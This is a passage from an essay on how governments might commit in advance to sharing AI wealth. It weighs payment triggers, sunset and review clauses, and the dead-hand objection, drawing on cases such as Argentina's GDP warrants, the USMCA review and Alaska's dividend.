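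Four investment firms sued Argentina in London in 2019. Picken (2023), in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, found for them on the adjustment clause and so didn't need to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. The award was €1.33 billion. Argentina argued on appeal that the ruling tied payments to an outdated measure and might force it to pay during a recession (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina warns of debt woes if US$1.5-billion award not reversed*). It lost the appeal in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case that October.

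The court had made Argentina deposit almost €310 million with a neutral holder as a condition of its appeal. QOSHE's *GDP coupon case* (2024) reports that the investors took that money after they won. Most of the rest is still unpaid. In PR Newswire's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026), the investors put the outstanding amount at about €1.6 billion and announced a new lawsuit that disputes Argentina's growth figures for 2014 to 2024. More than a decade later, rich investors with a written contract and access to a foreign court are still waiting for most of one year's payment, which is longer than a family that had lost its wages could wait.

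However, the clause that won the case is worth copying. It specified what would happen if the statistic changed, so the judge could rule without determining anyone's motives.

### When parliament softens the formula

Sweden's public pension system has a trigger that cuts payments without requiring a vote in parliament. Each year officials compare what the system owes with what it has, which is mostly the value of future contributions plus a reserve fund. If it has less than it owes, pensions and pension accounts grow more slowly until the system balances again.

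Pensions normally rise by the growth in average income minus 1.6 percentage points, so if incomes grow by 2 per cent, pensions rise by about 0.4 per cent. If the ratio is 0.97, the new pension is instead 1.02 × 0.97 ÷ 1.016 of the old one, or about 0.974, which is a cut of 2.6 per cent.

The financial crisis of 2008 shrank the reserve fund and lowered the ratio to about 0.97, which meant a large pension cut in 2010, an election year. Parliament changed the formula in 2009 to use the fund's three-year average value, and the ratio rose to about 0.98. Pensions still fell by about 3 per cent in 2010 and by more than 4 per cent in 2011, partly because averaging had delayed some of the loss. The government also cut pensioners' taxes to offset some of the loss.

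Politicians softened the rule at its first real test but did not abolish it, partly because the main parties had designed the system together. Their change showed how easily a small technical adjustment can alter what a trigger pays, and it favoured pensioners, who vote. If the owners of AI had more influence than the public when a payment fell due, a similar adjustment could favour the owners.

### Benefits that switch themselves off

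American unemployment insurance has had an automatic extension since 1970. When a state's labour market is bad enough, people who have used up their regular benefits can usually get another 13 weeks. Under the standard test, the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits must be at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

The measure leaves out people whose regular benefits have run out and people who have never had a job. In 2008 few states passed the test in time to help the first people who needed it, and Congress set up a separate emergency programme that summer. The comparison with earlier years can also switch the benefits off while jobs are still scarce.

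States may add a second test, which requires total unemployment of at least 6.5 per cent and at least 110 per cent of its level in either of the previous two years. If unemployment is 4 per cent in the first year, 7 per cent in the second and 9 per cent from then on, the extension starts in the second year and stops in the fifth, because unemployment is still 9 per cent but no higher than in the previous two years. Many states were on course to lose the extension this way after the financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let them look back three years instead of two.

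A test of whether conditions have recently got worse suits a recession because recessions end. If AI raised unemployment permanently, the test would end the help just as people found out that their jobs weren't coming back.

### Telling displacement from ordinary turnover

The statistics may not show anything unusual at first. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, argue that the early disruption from mass displacement would look much like the job losses of an ordinary industrial revolution. American employers made 1.6 million layoffs in September 2026. If AI added 100,000 a month, the total would rise by about 6 per cent, which is easy to mistake for a normal fluctuation but would add up to 1.2 million jobs in a year.

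Leicht and Ball first propose better measurement. They want government statisticians to see AI companies' data on how customers use their products, because the companies know more than the government and have revenue at stake in how AI's effects are described. They also suggest preparing a subsidy for junior jobs before the evidence is conclusive. In their simplest version, employers could deduct half of a new worker's wage from their taxes in the first year, and the proportion would drop by ten percentage points each year. The scheme would end after perhaps a decade. They acknowledge that employers might exploit it if measurement doesn't improve.

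A law could also ignore the cause of job losses. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI's paper for suggesting help for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement". It compares this with the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It prefers benefits for all unemployed workers, who wouldn't have to prove that AI was responsible. A trigger that ignored the cause would also take effect in ordinary recessions. This would cost money, but most of it would go to people who had lost their jobs.

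Payers will also try to stay just below a threshold. Suppose a company owes a tenth of its whole profit once it earns $1 trillion. At $999 billion it keeps everything, and at $1,010 billion it keeps $909 billion. It would have to earn more than $1,111 billion to keep more than it would have by stopping at the threshold, so it might delay sales or move profits elsewhere. The Windfall Clause avoids this by charging only the profit above each threshold. A government could do the same with employment, by paying a tenth of the guaranteed income for each percentage point that employment fell below 70 per cent. Manipulating the employment figure by a tenth of a point would then save the government only 1 per cent of the full payment.

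### Which measure would suit AI?

| Trigger | It could miss the event if | It could go off wrongly because of |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People give up looking for work, so nobody counts them as unemployed | Any recession |
| Labour share | A few remaining workers earn enormous salaries | A decline that began decades before AI |
| AI companies' profits | Chipmakers, landowners or AI's business customers get the money | A short boom |
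| Capability tests | Developers hide what their systems can do | Systems that pass years before employers use them |

The labour share shows how hard it is to set a threshold. If the American share kept falling at its average pace since the early 1950s, it would drop from 53 per cent to a threshold of 50 in about 19 years even if AI had no effect. A lower threshold would avoid this but might leave people waiting through years of falling wages.

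Capability tests have the opposite problem, because they could trigger a commitment very early. OpenAI has written that technical capability doesn't automatically or immediately displace workers, since employers still have to reorganise work and deal with errors and regulation. Companies that would owe money after passing a test would also have a reason to do badly on it, or to choose the test themselves.

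Profits are closer to what people would want to share, but companies other than AI developers may earn them. Leicht and Ball therefore prefer a general tax on company profits to a tax on AI developers, since the gains will probably show up as profit at some company. A trigger could likewise use all company profits as a share of national income.

For guaranteed incomes, the share of adults in work seems better than any measure in the table, because it reflects both the graduate who has never found a job and the clerk who has stopped looking. Hanson's participation rate doesn't do this as well, because it counts people searching for work the same as people who have it. If half the country lost their jobs and kept applying for others, his insurance wouldn't pay out. The employment rate also falls when populations age or more people study, so it would be best to count only people between about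 25 and 54, with a separate count for recent graduates.

A law could use two measures and pay if either passes its threshold. If each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting mass displacement in time, and the two were independent, at least one would detect it 84 per cent of the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 19 per cent. The extra false alarms are acceptable if payments shrink again afterwards, since missing mass displacement would do far more harm.

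### What somebody has to pay in beforehand

By the time a commitment takes effect, the people it protects may have little bargaining power left. How much they get will depend largely on what someone else already holds for them. Under the Windfall Clause, companies owe almost nothing until their profits become enormous, so payment depends on the contract and on a court that can still enforce it against one of the richest companies in the world.

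Suppose a government wants to guarantee $20,000 each to 100 million people for one year, a total of $2 trillion. If tickets like Hanson's cost $5 for every $100 of assets, it could buy enough for $100 billion. If it waited until investors thought the jobs were as likely as not to disappear, the same tickets would cost about $1 trillion. Ten years of payments would cost ten times as much in either case. To buy at the $5 price, the government would also have to find investors willing to put $1.9 trillion into the other tickets, and they would lose all of it if the jobs disappeared.

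AI companies could instead deposit shares with a trustee who had no stake in the outcome, and get them back if the event had not happened by the set date. An early capability test might still be useful here. Passing it could oblige the companies to start depositing shares, while payments to the public would wait until employment fell. A false alarm would then tie up some shares for a few years but do the companies little other harm.

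The assets would have to be outside the control of the companies and, as far as possible, of any one government. They should also be spread widely enough to keep their value in an automated economy. The authorities would need an up-to-date list of who is owed money and a system that can pay them all at once. Similarly, OpenAI's summary says existing benefit programmes should work properly at scale before anyone adds automatic support to them.

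A deposit of even one year's income would help. Argentina's creditors had the money to spend years in court. With a year's income, people without that kind of money could at least eat while they sued, voted or campaigned for the rest.

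## Do sunset clauses and renegotiation protect people or expose them?

If a parliament promised everyone in 2027 an income from AI wealth, it would probably get some details wrong, however carefully it chose the trigger. It could allow for later corrections with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or a review clause, which obliges the parties to meet again. Either would let people act early without committing themselves permanently. But people would enter the later talks with whatever leverage they still had, so a lot depends on what happens if those talks fail.

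### The appeal of an expiry date

Expiry dates on laws are an old idea. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that the American constitution lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to debate the army regularly in front of the voters. When the first Congress discussed a law on import duties, some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal.

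Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference is large because it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. A sunset clause therefore shifts the burden of winning a vote from the law's opponents to its supporters.

Gersen thinks temporary laws work best when legislators are very uncertain, because they can use what they have learned when the law comes up for renewal. An early deal with an expiry date would therefore keep some of the option value of waiting. Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen accepts that legislators might give a temporary law less thought, and that an expiry date gives opponents of a good law a scheduled chance to end it.

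A temporary promise also costs less than a permanent one. In Gersen's notation, a law that brings a benefit of v every year forever is worth v/(1 − δ) today, where δ is today's value of receiving 1 a year from now. If δ is 0.95, a payment of 100 a year forever is worth 2,000, and the first ten years of it are worth about 800. An AI company that would fight a permanent promise might accept a ten-year one.

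It is less clear that an expiry date wins over people who dislike a proposal. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients, and randomly varied whether the law would expire and whether its politics were liberal, conservative or neutral. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

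Company directors considering a tax may think differently from people answering a survey. But if an expiry date also failed to sway the owners of AI, people would have given up a permanent claim and gained nothing in return.

### What happens when the talks fail

The reversion rule determines whether the old terms continue or lapse if renegotiation fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and the owners of AI share 100 equally until the deal comes up for renewal. By then, people could get only 5 without a deal, and the owners could make 80 on their own. If the deal lapses, a new one adds only 15 to their combined 85, and splitting that gain equally leaves people with 12.5 in total. If the old terms continue until both sides agree to change them, people can refuse any offer below 50.

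In general, if the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, people get

50 + (p − o)/2,

where p is what people would have if the talks failed and o is what the owners would have.

| If the talks fail | People's fallback | Owners' fallback | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole deal lapses | 5 | 80 | 12.5 |
| The deal lapses, but the owners must still pay people 25 | 30 | 55 | 37.5 |
| The old terms continue | 50 | 50 | 50 |

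The reversion rule, which sets what happens when a deal expires, matters more than the date of the review. Suppose people have lost their leverage by year 10. If the deal lapses then, they get 50 a year for ten years and 12.5 a year afterwards, an average of about 22 a year over 40 years. If it lapses in year 20 instead, the average is about 31. If the old terms continue, people get 50 a year throughout, whenever the review takes place.

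People get that 50 only if somebody enforces the old terms. The owners could make 80 by ignoring them, so a court or government would have to be able to impose a penalty of more than 30. Continuing the old terms can also preserve a mistake, such as a tax on the wrong companies. People might then receive 8 instead of 50, and the owners who escaped the tax could refuse to change the terms.

An expiry date may also cause trouble before it arrives. Forethought warns that two countries that know their deal is about to end might race for the strongest bargaining position, which could cause the deal to unravel. Suppose two equally strong countries split 100 until 2047, and each can spend 10 on weapons that would raise what it would get without a deal by 30. If only one does this, it gains 15 at the renewal and comes out 5 ahead. If both do, each still gets 50 but has wasted 10.

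The race between people and the owners of AI would probably be one-sided. In the formula, the owners gain half a unit at renewal for every unit they add to their own fallback or take from people's. This would give them an extra reason, for example, to finish automating the power stations before the deal expired. People could do much less to improve their own position.

### Agreements that outlast failed talks

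Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, including seven that claimed parts of the continent. The treaty freezes those claims for as long as it lasts, and it has no end date. Thirty years after it took effect in 1961, any country with a vote under the treaty gained the right to call a conference to review it. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

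No country has called the conference. In 1991 the members instead signed a protocol that bans mining. Countries gain the right to request a review of the ban in 2048, which newspapers sometimes misreport as the year it expires. The ban would continue unless they agreed to change it, and a change would take effect only if every country that had a vote in 1991 ratified it. If an approved change had not taken effect after three years, a country that wanted it could withdraw.

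The treaty has lasted through the Cold War and the collapse of one of its main signatories. But nobody has had much to gain by breaking it, because mining beneath kilometres of ice costs far more than mining elsewhere, whereas the owners of AI could gain enormously by breaking a promise to share their profits.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is a harder test, because the strongest party became dissatisfied with it. American negotiators wanted the agreement to lapse after five years unless all three countries renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected, and the three settled on a term of 16 years with a review after six. If they all agreed at the review, they would extend the term; otherwise they would meet every year while the agreement continued until 2036.

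At the review of the USMCA on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico wanted to renew the agreement and the United States refused, according to Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026). Goods that qualified for low tariffs still qualified the next day. Under the original American proposal, the United States could have ended the agreement in 2025 by doing nothing.

But the protection is incomplete. According to National Law Review's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews but Does Not Alter Current Trade*, any member country can withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States can still impose tariffs on national security grounds. In the illustration, a right to leave on the same notice would remove most of people's protection. The owners could pay at the rate of 50 a year for six months and then bargain from fallbacks of 5 for people and 80 for themselves, so people would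 average about 14 a year over a decade.

The United States had not given notice of withdrawal from the USMCA by late November 2026. Leaving would hurt many Americans, since trade with Canada and Mexico exceeded $1.58 trillion in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *USMCA enters uncertain future after U.S. rejects automatic renewal* (2026). Mexico is the largest buyer of American corn, and the corn growers' association had lobbied for renewal. Canada and Mexico therefore still have leverage in addition to a helpful clause. Legal 500 expects that the United States could use the yearly reviews to demand concessions and that companies may hesitate to invest while the agreement's future is uncertain.

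### When renegotiation helps the weaker side

Renegotiation favours whichever side is gaining leverage, which is not always the side that started out stronger. In 1964 a group of mostly Western governments founded Intelsat to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the rockets and the technology, so its representative, the company Comsat, received 61 per cent of the ownership and votes and managed the system. New members could dilute that share, but not below about 50.6 per cent.

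European governments accepted these terms only as an interim arrangement. The members were supposed to have a permanent agreement in place by the start of 1970, but the interim terms would continue until it took effect. Negotiations opened in Washington in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. Comsat kept its majority under the interim terms, so the Americans had a reason to delay.

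The other members still won most of what they wanted. The permanent agreement tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. By the end of the 1970s Comsat had handed management to an international staff.

The Americans made concessions partly because a satellite system is little use without stations in other countries to receive the calls. Dozens more countries had joined since 1964, which made the other members' cooperation more valuable. An interim deal would also suit people well if they expected the owners of AI to need them more over the next decade, but most arguments for securing claims early rest on the assumption that the owners will need them less.

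### Payments that stop if nobody votes

The American Rescue Plan of March 2021, which bailed out the failing multi-employer pension funds, also expanded the child tax credit for a single year. The credit rose from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and the poorest families became eligible for the full amount. From July to December, the government paid half of it in monthly instalments.

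Child poverty, on the official measure that counts tax credits and other benefits, fell from 9.7 per cent in 2020 to 5.2 per cent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022, after the expansion of the child tax credit had ended. Other pandemic aid, including cheques sent to most households, also stopped, so the credit doesn't explain the whole rise. The Census Bureau estimated that the expansion kept about 2.1 million children out of poverty in 2021, which lowered the child poverty rate by roughly 3 percentage points.

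A permanent expansion would have had a far higher estimated cost, and supporters hoped that a year of payments would make the credit too popular to drop. The House passed a one-year extension in November 2021. The Senate was split evenly between the parties, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, would not support the bill that contained the extension. His objections included the cost and the lack of a work requirement. The payments therefore expired without either house having to vote against them.

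Other temporary tax provisions have fared better. A 2017 law cut income taxes for most Americans until the end of 2025. Underhill and Ayres report that critics suspected the expiry dates were meant to hide the law's cost, which was projected at $1.5 trillion with them and $2.2 trillion without. Congress made most of the cuts permanent in July 2025.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers an explanation for such differences. Renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns when it expires. In 2021 that policy was the old $2,000 credit, which Manchin could accept. In 2025 it was a tax rise for most households, which hardly anyone in Congress wanted.

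An agreement on AI wealth could include a clause that automatically raises the public's share, say from 50 to 60, whenever talks fail. The owners would then be the ones in a hurry to settle. They would presumably resist such a clause at the start, and somebody would still have to enforce it.

Congress gave the pension funds rescued by the same law their money up front, so they didn't need a renewal, but parents had to rely on the next Congress for one.

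### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska protects its oil fund in the constitution but lets politicians decide the payments from it. In 1976 voters approved an amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment approved by voters.

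An ordinary law sets the formula for Alaska's yearly dividend. Officials take 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the past five years and divide half of it among eligible residents, which comes to slightly more than half of an average year's income. Legislators followed the formula for over three decades, until Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend during a budget crisis. The total fell from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million, and each eligible resident received $1,022.

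One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the formula to operate without a yearly vote, which would have put it beyond the governor's veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), because the constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose and the amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year. In effect, the dividend has a one-year sunset clause and reverts to zero if the legislature doesn't renew it.

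The procedure also makes cuts easier than increases. A governor can reduce an item in the budget but can't raise it, as KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026) notes. Restoring a vetoed item takes the votes of three quarters of the legislature, so a governor with the support of just over a quarter of legislators can halve the dividend.

The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,600. A House committee wanted roughly $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. The House instead chose about $1,500, and the Republican minority leader predicted that the dividend would only fall from there (KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)).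 Nearly 600,000 people eventually qualified for $1,000 plus $200 towards energy bills, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today.

The protected part has done much better. The fund reached $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). A $1,000 dividend takes less than a sixth of that transfer.

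The rest also benefits Alaskans by paying for public services. In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), one senator asks whether people would rather have large cheques or schools that aren't falling apart, and another says the state would otherwise need an income or sales tax. Economists quoted in the article compare cutting the dividend to a regressive tax, since it takes the same amount from every resident and hurts the poorest most. Both sides have a reasonable case, but a family that relied on the dividend would have found that the constitution protected the fund and not the dividend.

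### Safer ways to stay flexible

A rule could allow changes only in people's favour. American Social Security pensions work roughly like this, because they rise with prices and don't fall when prices do. The disadvantage is that payments can't fall in bad years. Irish landlords used to write shop leases that let the rent rise at a review but never fall. After the 2008 crash many shops were still paying boom-time rents, and Ireland banned the clause in new leases from 2010.

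Suppose people receive 10 per cent of output, and a boom raises output from 100 to 150 and their payment from 10 to 15. If output then falls to 60, a rule that the payment can never fall would give them a quarter of output. Owners who foresee this will fight every increase, because they could never reverse it. The rule would also have to set the payment in a unit that holds its value.

An outside body could set the terms if the parties can't agree. Britain's Low Pay Commission, whose members come from unions, employers and universities, recommends the minimum wage each year, and governments usually accept its figure. A body with binding powers would change what each side gets if talks fail. If everyone expected it to award people 40 of the 100, people would refuse to settle for much less, however weak their bargaining position had become.

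In return, both sides would give up control to people they couldn't vote out, and whoever appointed the members would have great influence. Forethought, which would let AI systems judge some private deals, admits that the parties would have to negotiate which system to use and how to word its instructions. In a dispute over AI wealth, one party might have built the AI system that judges the case.

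Supermajorities make changes harder. A constitution could require two thirds of parliament to cut people's payments but only half to raise them. In a parliament of 100, the owners would then need 67 allies instead of 51. That is useful protection if they have influence over some parties, and not much if they fund nearly all of them. The cost is that a minority can block a cut that most voters want, perhaps because the country can't afford the payments. (Whether today's voters may tie their successors' hands at all is a separate moral question.)

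The effect of a supermajority rule depends as much on which decision it covers as on how large a majority it requires. Alaska requires three quarters of its legislators to override a veto or to draw on the state's savings, and both rules have helped to keep the dividend small. A two-thirds requirement in an ordinary law is also weak protection, because a later parliament can usually repeal it by a simple majority.

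The remaining option is to fix a core and leave the details adjustable. Alaska did this, but left the payments adjustable too. In a safer version, the constitution might require that half of what the fund distributes each year go to residents in equal amounts, and let legislators decide how to invest the money, when to pay it and how people apply. If the fund distributed $3.8 billion in a year, each of 600,000 residents would get about $3,170.

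That would cost the state about $1.3 billion more than a $1,000 dividend does, roughly a fifth of its general-purpose budget. Legislators would have to raise taxes or close schools to cover it. A fixed core therefore limits how far later parliaments can respond to a crisis, and its value depends on what the drafters chose to put in it.

Expiry dates may be more useful for the privileges that companies receive. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of American states, which found that sunset laws for government agencies and regulations worked best when legislators had to actively renew them and the threat of expiry was credible. A review also strengthens whoever must agree to the renewal. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that legislatures use against governors.

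Parliament could use the same tool by making AI companies' tax relief, like the short permits discussed earlier, expire every few years unless it voted to renew it. People's payments would continue unless Parliament voted to change them. Some companies would build less, or build elsewhere, because they couldn't count on renewal. Parliament might accept slower growth to keep its leverage over the companies.

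## May people now bind those who come later?

Later voters can still end a payment that continues until Parliament votes to stop it, but a constitutional guarantee works by blocking some future majority, most of whom may have been children or unborn when the drafters wrote it. The dead-hand objection is that people who are gone should not rule the living. If it is right, it counts against the strongest protections that people could secure for themselves now.

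### Laws that die with their makers

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to France, sent the best-known version of the objection to James Madison. *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use something and live off what it produces, without owning it. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that this idea was already commonplace. Jefferson went further and worked out an expiry date.

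Jefferson held that a majority can bind everyone only while most of the adults who could have taken part are alive. To work out how long that is, he took a French table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died and imagined a society in which that many babies were born every year. Half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead 18 years and 8 months later. He rounded this up and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution expires after 19 years.

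His example was a king who borrows from lenders in Genoa so that his generation can "eat, drink, and be merry". The French pay nothing for 19 years and then 12.5 per cent of the loan every year for ever, so the payments fall on people who had no share in the spending. (At 5 per cent interest these terms are fair to the lenders, since 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5 per cent of 253 is 12.6.)

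A parliament could strike the same bargain over AI by accepting large cheques for everyone alive in 2027 and promising the companies that nobody would ever tax their profits. Jefferson's objection to that deal seems decisive.

He also answered the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He wrote that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct every proposal, so a bad law can survive for decades even though no majority would pass it again.

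Thomas Paine made a narrower objection. Edmund Burke had cited the English Parliament's promise, a century earlier, that the people and their descendants would submit to William and Mary and their heirs for ever. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that no parliament could have the right to control posterity until "the end of time". He did not object to old laws as such, because if the living could repeal a law and hadn't done so, he took that as their consent. His argument therefore applies to a clause that forbids change, but not to a long-lasting guarantee that later generations can repeal.

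### What the living owe for what they inherit

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replies that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. If they use the roads, farms and buildings that the dead left, they owe something in return. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. The Americans had borrowed to win their independence, and 19 years might not be long enough to repay that debt. Madison's condition is that the living should not owe more than their predecessors passed on to them.

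He also thought that automatic expiry would do great harm. If all laws lapsed together, most property rights would lapse too, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the date approached, and shrewd people would gain at everyone else's expense. A government refounded every generation would lose the respect that comes with age, and there might be a gap between governments.

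Madison's solution was tacit assent, the idea that people accept an established law if they don't object to it. Without tacit assent, he wrote, even majority rule would fail, because nobody born later had agreed to be outvoted. *Thomas Paine versus Edmund Burke, Part 4* calls the appeal to tacit consent "a standard escape hatch" for theories that base government on individual agreement.

Madison makes a very strong practical case against Jefferson's remedy of expiry, but it doesn't show that the dead have any authority. The argument from tacit assent is convincing only where repeal is a realistic option. If 60 per cent of voters want to change a clause and the constitution requires two thirds, the clause stays, but that doesn't mean they agree with it. The argument from inheritance is stronger, though Madison takes it too far when he says the living must carry out the wishes of the dead in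 return, because someone who inherits a house can be grateful for it without being obliged to keep it as it was.

Madison didn't reject the principle altogether. He wanted Congress to keep it in view as "a salutary curb" on burdening later generations unjustly.

### Rules that make choice possible

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes gave a more modern defence of binding rules in the 1980s. He argued that constitutions enable people to make decisions as well as limiting what they can decide. A country can't hold an election until it has rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and if each generation had to settle those rules afresh, it would have little time for anything else. Similarly, the rules of chess restrict where a player can move a bishop, but nobody could play without them.

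The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster had compared such rules to Ulysses ordering his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A person who foresees his own weakness can be freer if he binds himself. But Elster had second thoughts, which he explained in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Constitution-makers are usually binding other people, such as their political opponents or later generations. And because the people who enforce a constitution are part of the society it restrains, nothing outside that society holds it to the rules.

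The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a further difficulty. Ulysses knew the song would make him irrational, whereas later citizens who reject a clause may be thinking clearly and disagree with its drafters. Calling their disagreement weakness assumes the drafters were right.

Despite these criticisms, Holmes's defence still holds for rules that later people need in order to choose at all. It covers a right to vote and, less directly, an income that keeps people fed, housed and able to take part in politics. It doesn't cover every constitutional rule. For example, it doesn't cover a clause that gives a certain company 80 per cent of all profits, because that clause doesn't enable anyone to decide anything.

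### How societies have limited the dead

English judges began to develop a limit on private wills in 1682. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift fails if it could take effect more than 21 years after the death of everyone alive when it was made. A woman can leave a house to her son for life and then to his children, but not to whichever of her descendants are alive in 200 years. The rule stops people from controlling who gets their property for much more than a century.

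Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandchildren then living had died. His will obeyed the rule, but people calculated that the fortune might become one of the largest in the country. This alarmed Parliament, which in 1800 restricted such accumulation in future wills. By the time Thellusson's trust ended in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the growth.

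Charities are exempt from the rule and can last for ever, but courts or regulators can redirect their money if the original purpose becomes impossible or pointless. That is a reasonable model for a public fund, which could have a permanent purpose but instructions that can be changed.

The limits on how long rich families can tie up wealth in trusts have been weakening. England and Wales now allow 125 years for most new trusts, and many American states have abolished the old limit or extended it by centuries, partly to attract trust business.

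Constitutions usually end without any rule that sets an expiry date. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, report that only half last more than 19 years, the limit Jefferson proposed. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a paper by the same researchers, gives a mean of 17 years since 1789. Lifespans vary widely by region. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives averages of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, while the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counts 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America, with a mean lifespan of 43 years.

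The short lives of these constitutions don't vindicate Jefferson, because coups and crises ended many of them, and a coup doesn't prove that the living have had their say. But few constitutions have bound anyone for long, which weakens the dead-hand objection in practice. It equally weakens the hope that a constitutional guarantee of income will protect people's grandchildren.

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if many groups help write them, if the text is detailed, and if they are fairly easy to amend. The American constitution has lasted since 1789 without any of these advantages, but Norway's fits the pattern. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached 100 years, and that the researchers credit the Norwegian constitution's 200 years mainly to how easily it can be changed. A member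 of parliament must propose an amendment soon after one general election, and parliament can't vote on it until after the next.

Such a delay suits an entitlement well. It would stop a panicked parliament from abolishing people's payments in a week, but later voters could still elect members who promised to abolish them. A completely rigid clause might protect the payments for less time, if its opponents eventually replaced the whole constitution to remove it. The statistics can't settle this, because countries with flexible constitutions may also be calmer for other reasons.

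### Payers, beneficiaries and decision-makers

An agreement on AI wealth would bind later people in three capacities, and the objection is not equally strong for each.

Later owners would have to pay even though they never signed anything. Madison's argument justifies binding them to the extent that they inherited their wealth. Someone who inherits a robot fleet from his parents, with a tenth of its income already owed to the public, is still far richer than if they had left him nothing. A floor passes Madison's test unless the economy shrinks so much that the floor costs owners more than they inherited. A percentage also passes, as long as it falls on inherited wealth. But a permanent division would also take a percentage of what a person built from scratch in 2090, for which she owes the people of 2027 much less.

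Binding later beneficiaries can wrong them even though they would only receive money. The first generation might accept a payment "in full settlement" and sign away any larger claim. It might also divide the claim among people alive today and let families pass on the shares. Suppose every adult starts with one share. In a family where each couple has one child, and each child marries into a family like their own, a great-grandchild holds eight shares. With four children to each couple, a great-grandchild holds an eighth of a share. The first great-grandchild has 64 times as much as the second only because of birth rates. A floor owed to every resident avoids this, because each newborn gets a claim of the same size.

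Later voters would lose some of their power to decide, and the objection is strongest on this point. The one option an entrenched floor removes is leaving people destitute in a country that could afford to support them. Few later majorities would have a good reason to want that option, and the destitute would find it hard to defend themselves in political debate. So Holmes's argument applies, and Waldron's counts mainly against fixing the amount. A constitution could guarantee food, housing and care and let parliament set the sum, although judges would then have to stop parliament from setting it at almost nothing.

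By contrast, a permanent division of all wealth would decide how much later people could spend on schools, defence, or needs that nobody has thought of yet. The best argument for a permanent public share is that people with a tiny fraction of the income might lose their political influence and be unable to change anything. That is a serious argument, but it supports only a share large enough to preserve their influence, not a rule that stops them from changing the share.

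### If the first generation never leaves

The expiry date Jefferson proposed depends on how quickly people die. If everyone lived to the same age and births were steady, half the adults alive on a given day would be dead after half an adult lifetime, which is about 30 years if people die at 80. If AI-assisted medicine let people live to 200, it would take about 90 years, and if nobody died, the date would never arrive.

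The living could then make the same complaint about each other. If nobody died and the adult population grew by 1 per cent a year, newcomers would outnumber the founders after about 70 years, although every founder would still be alive to defend the original bargain. The dead-hand objection is persuasive because people have to live under rules they had no part in making, whether or not the rule-makers are dead. Very long lives would also remove one of the usual ways fortunes break up, since nobody would inherit from an owner who didn't die.

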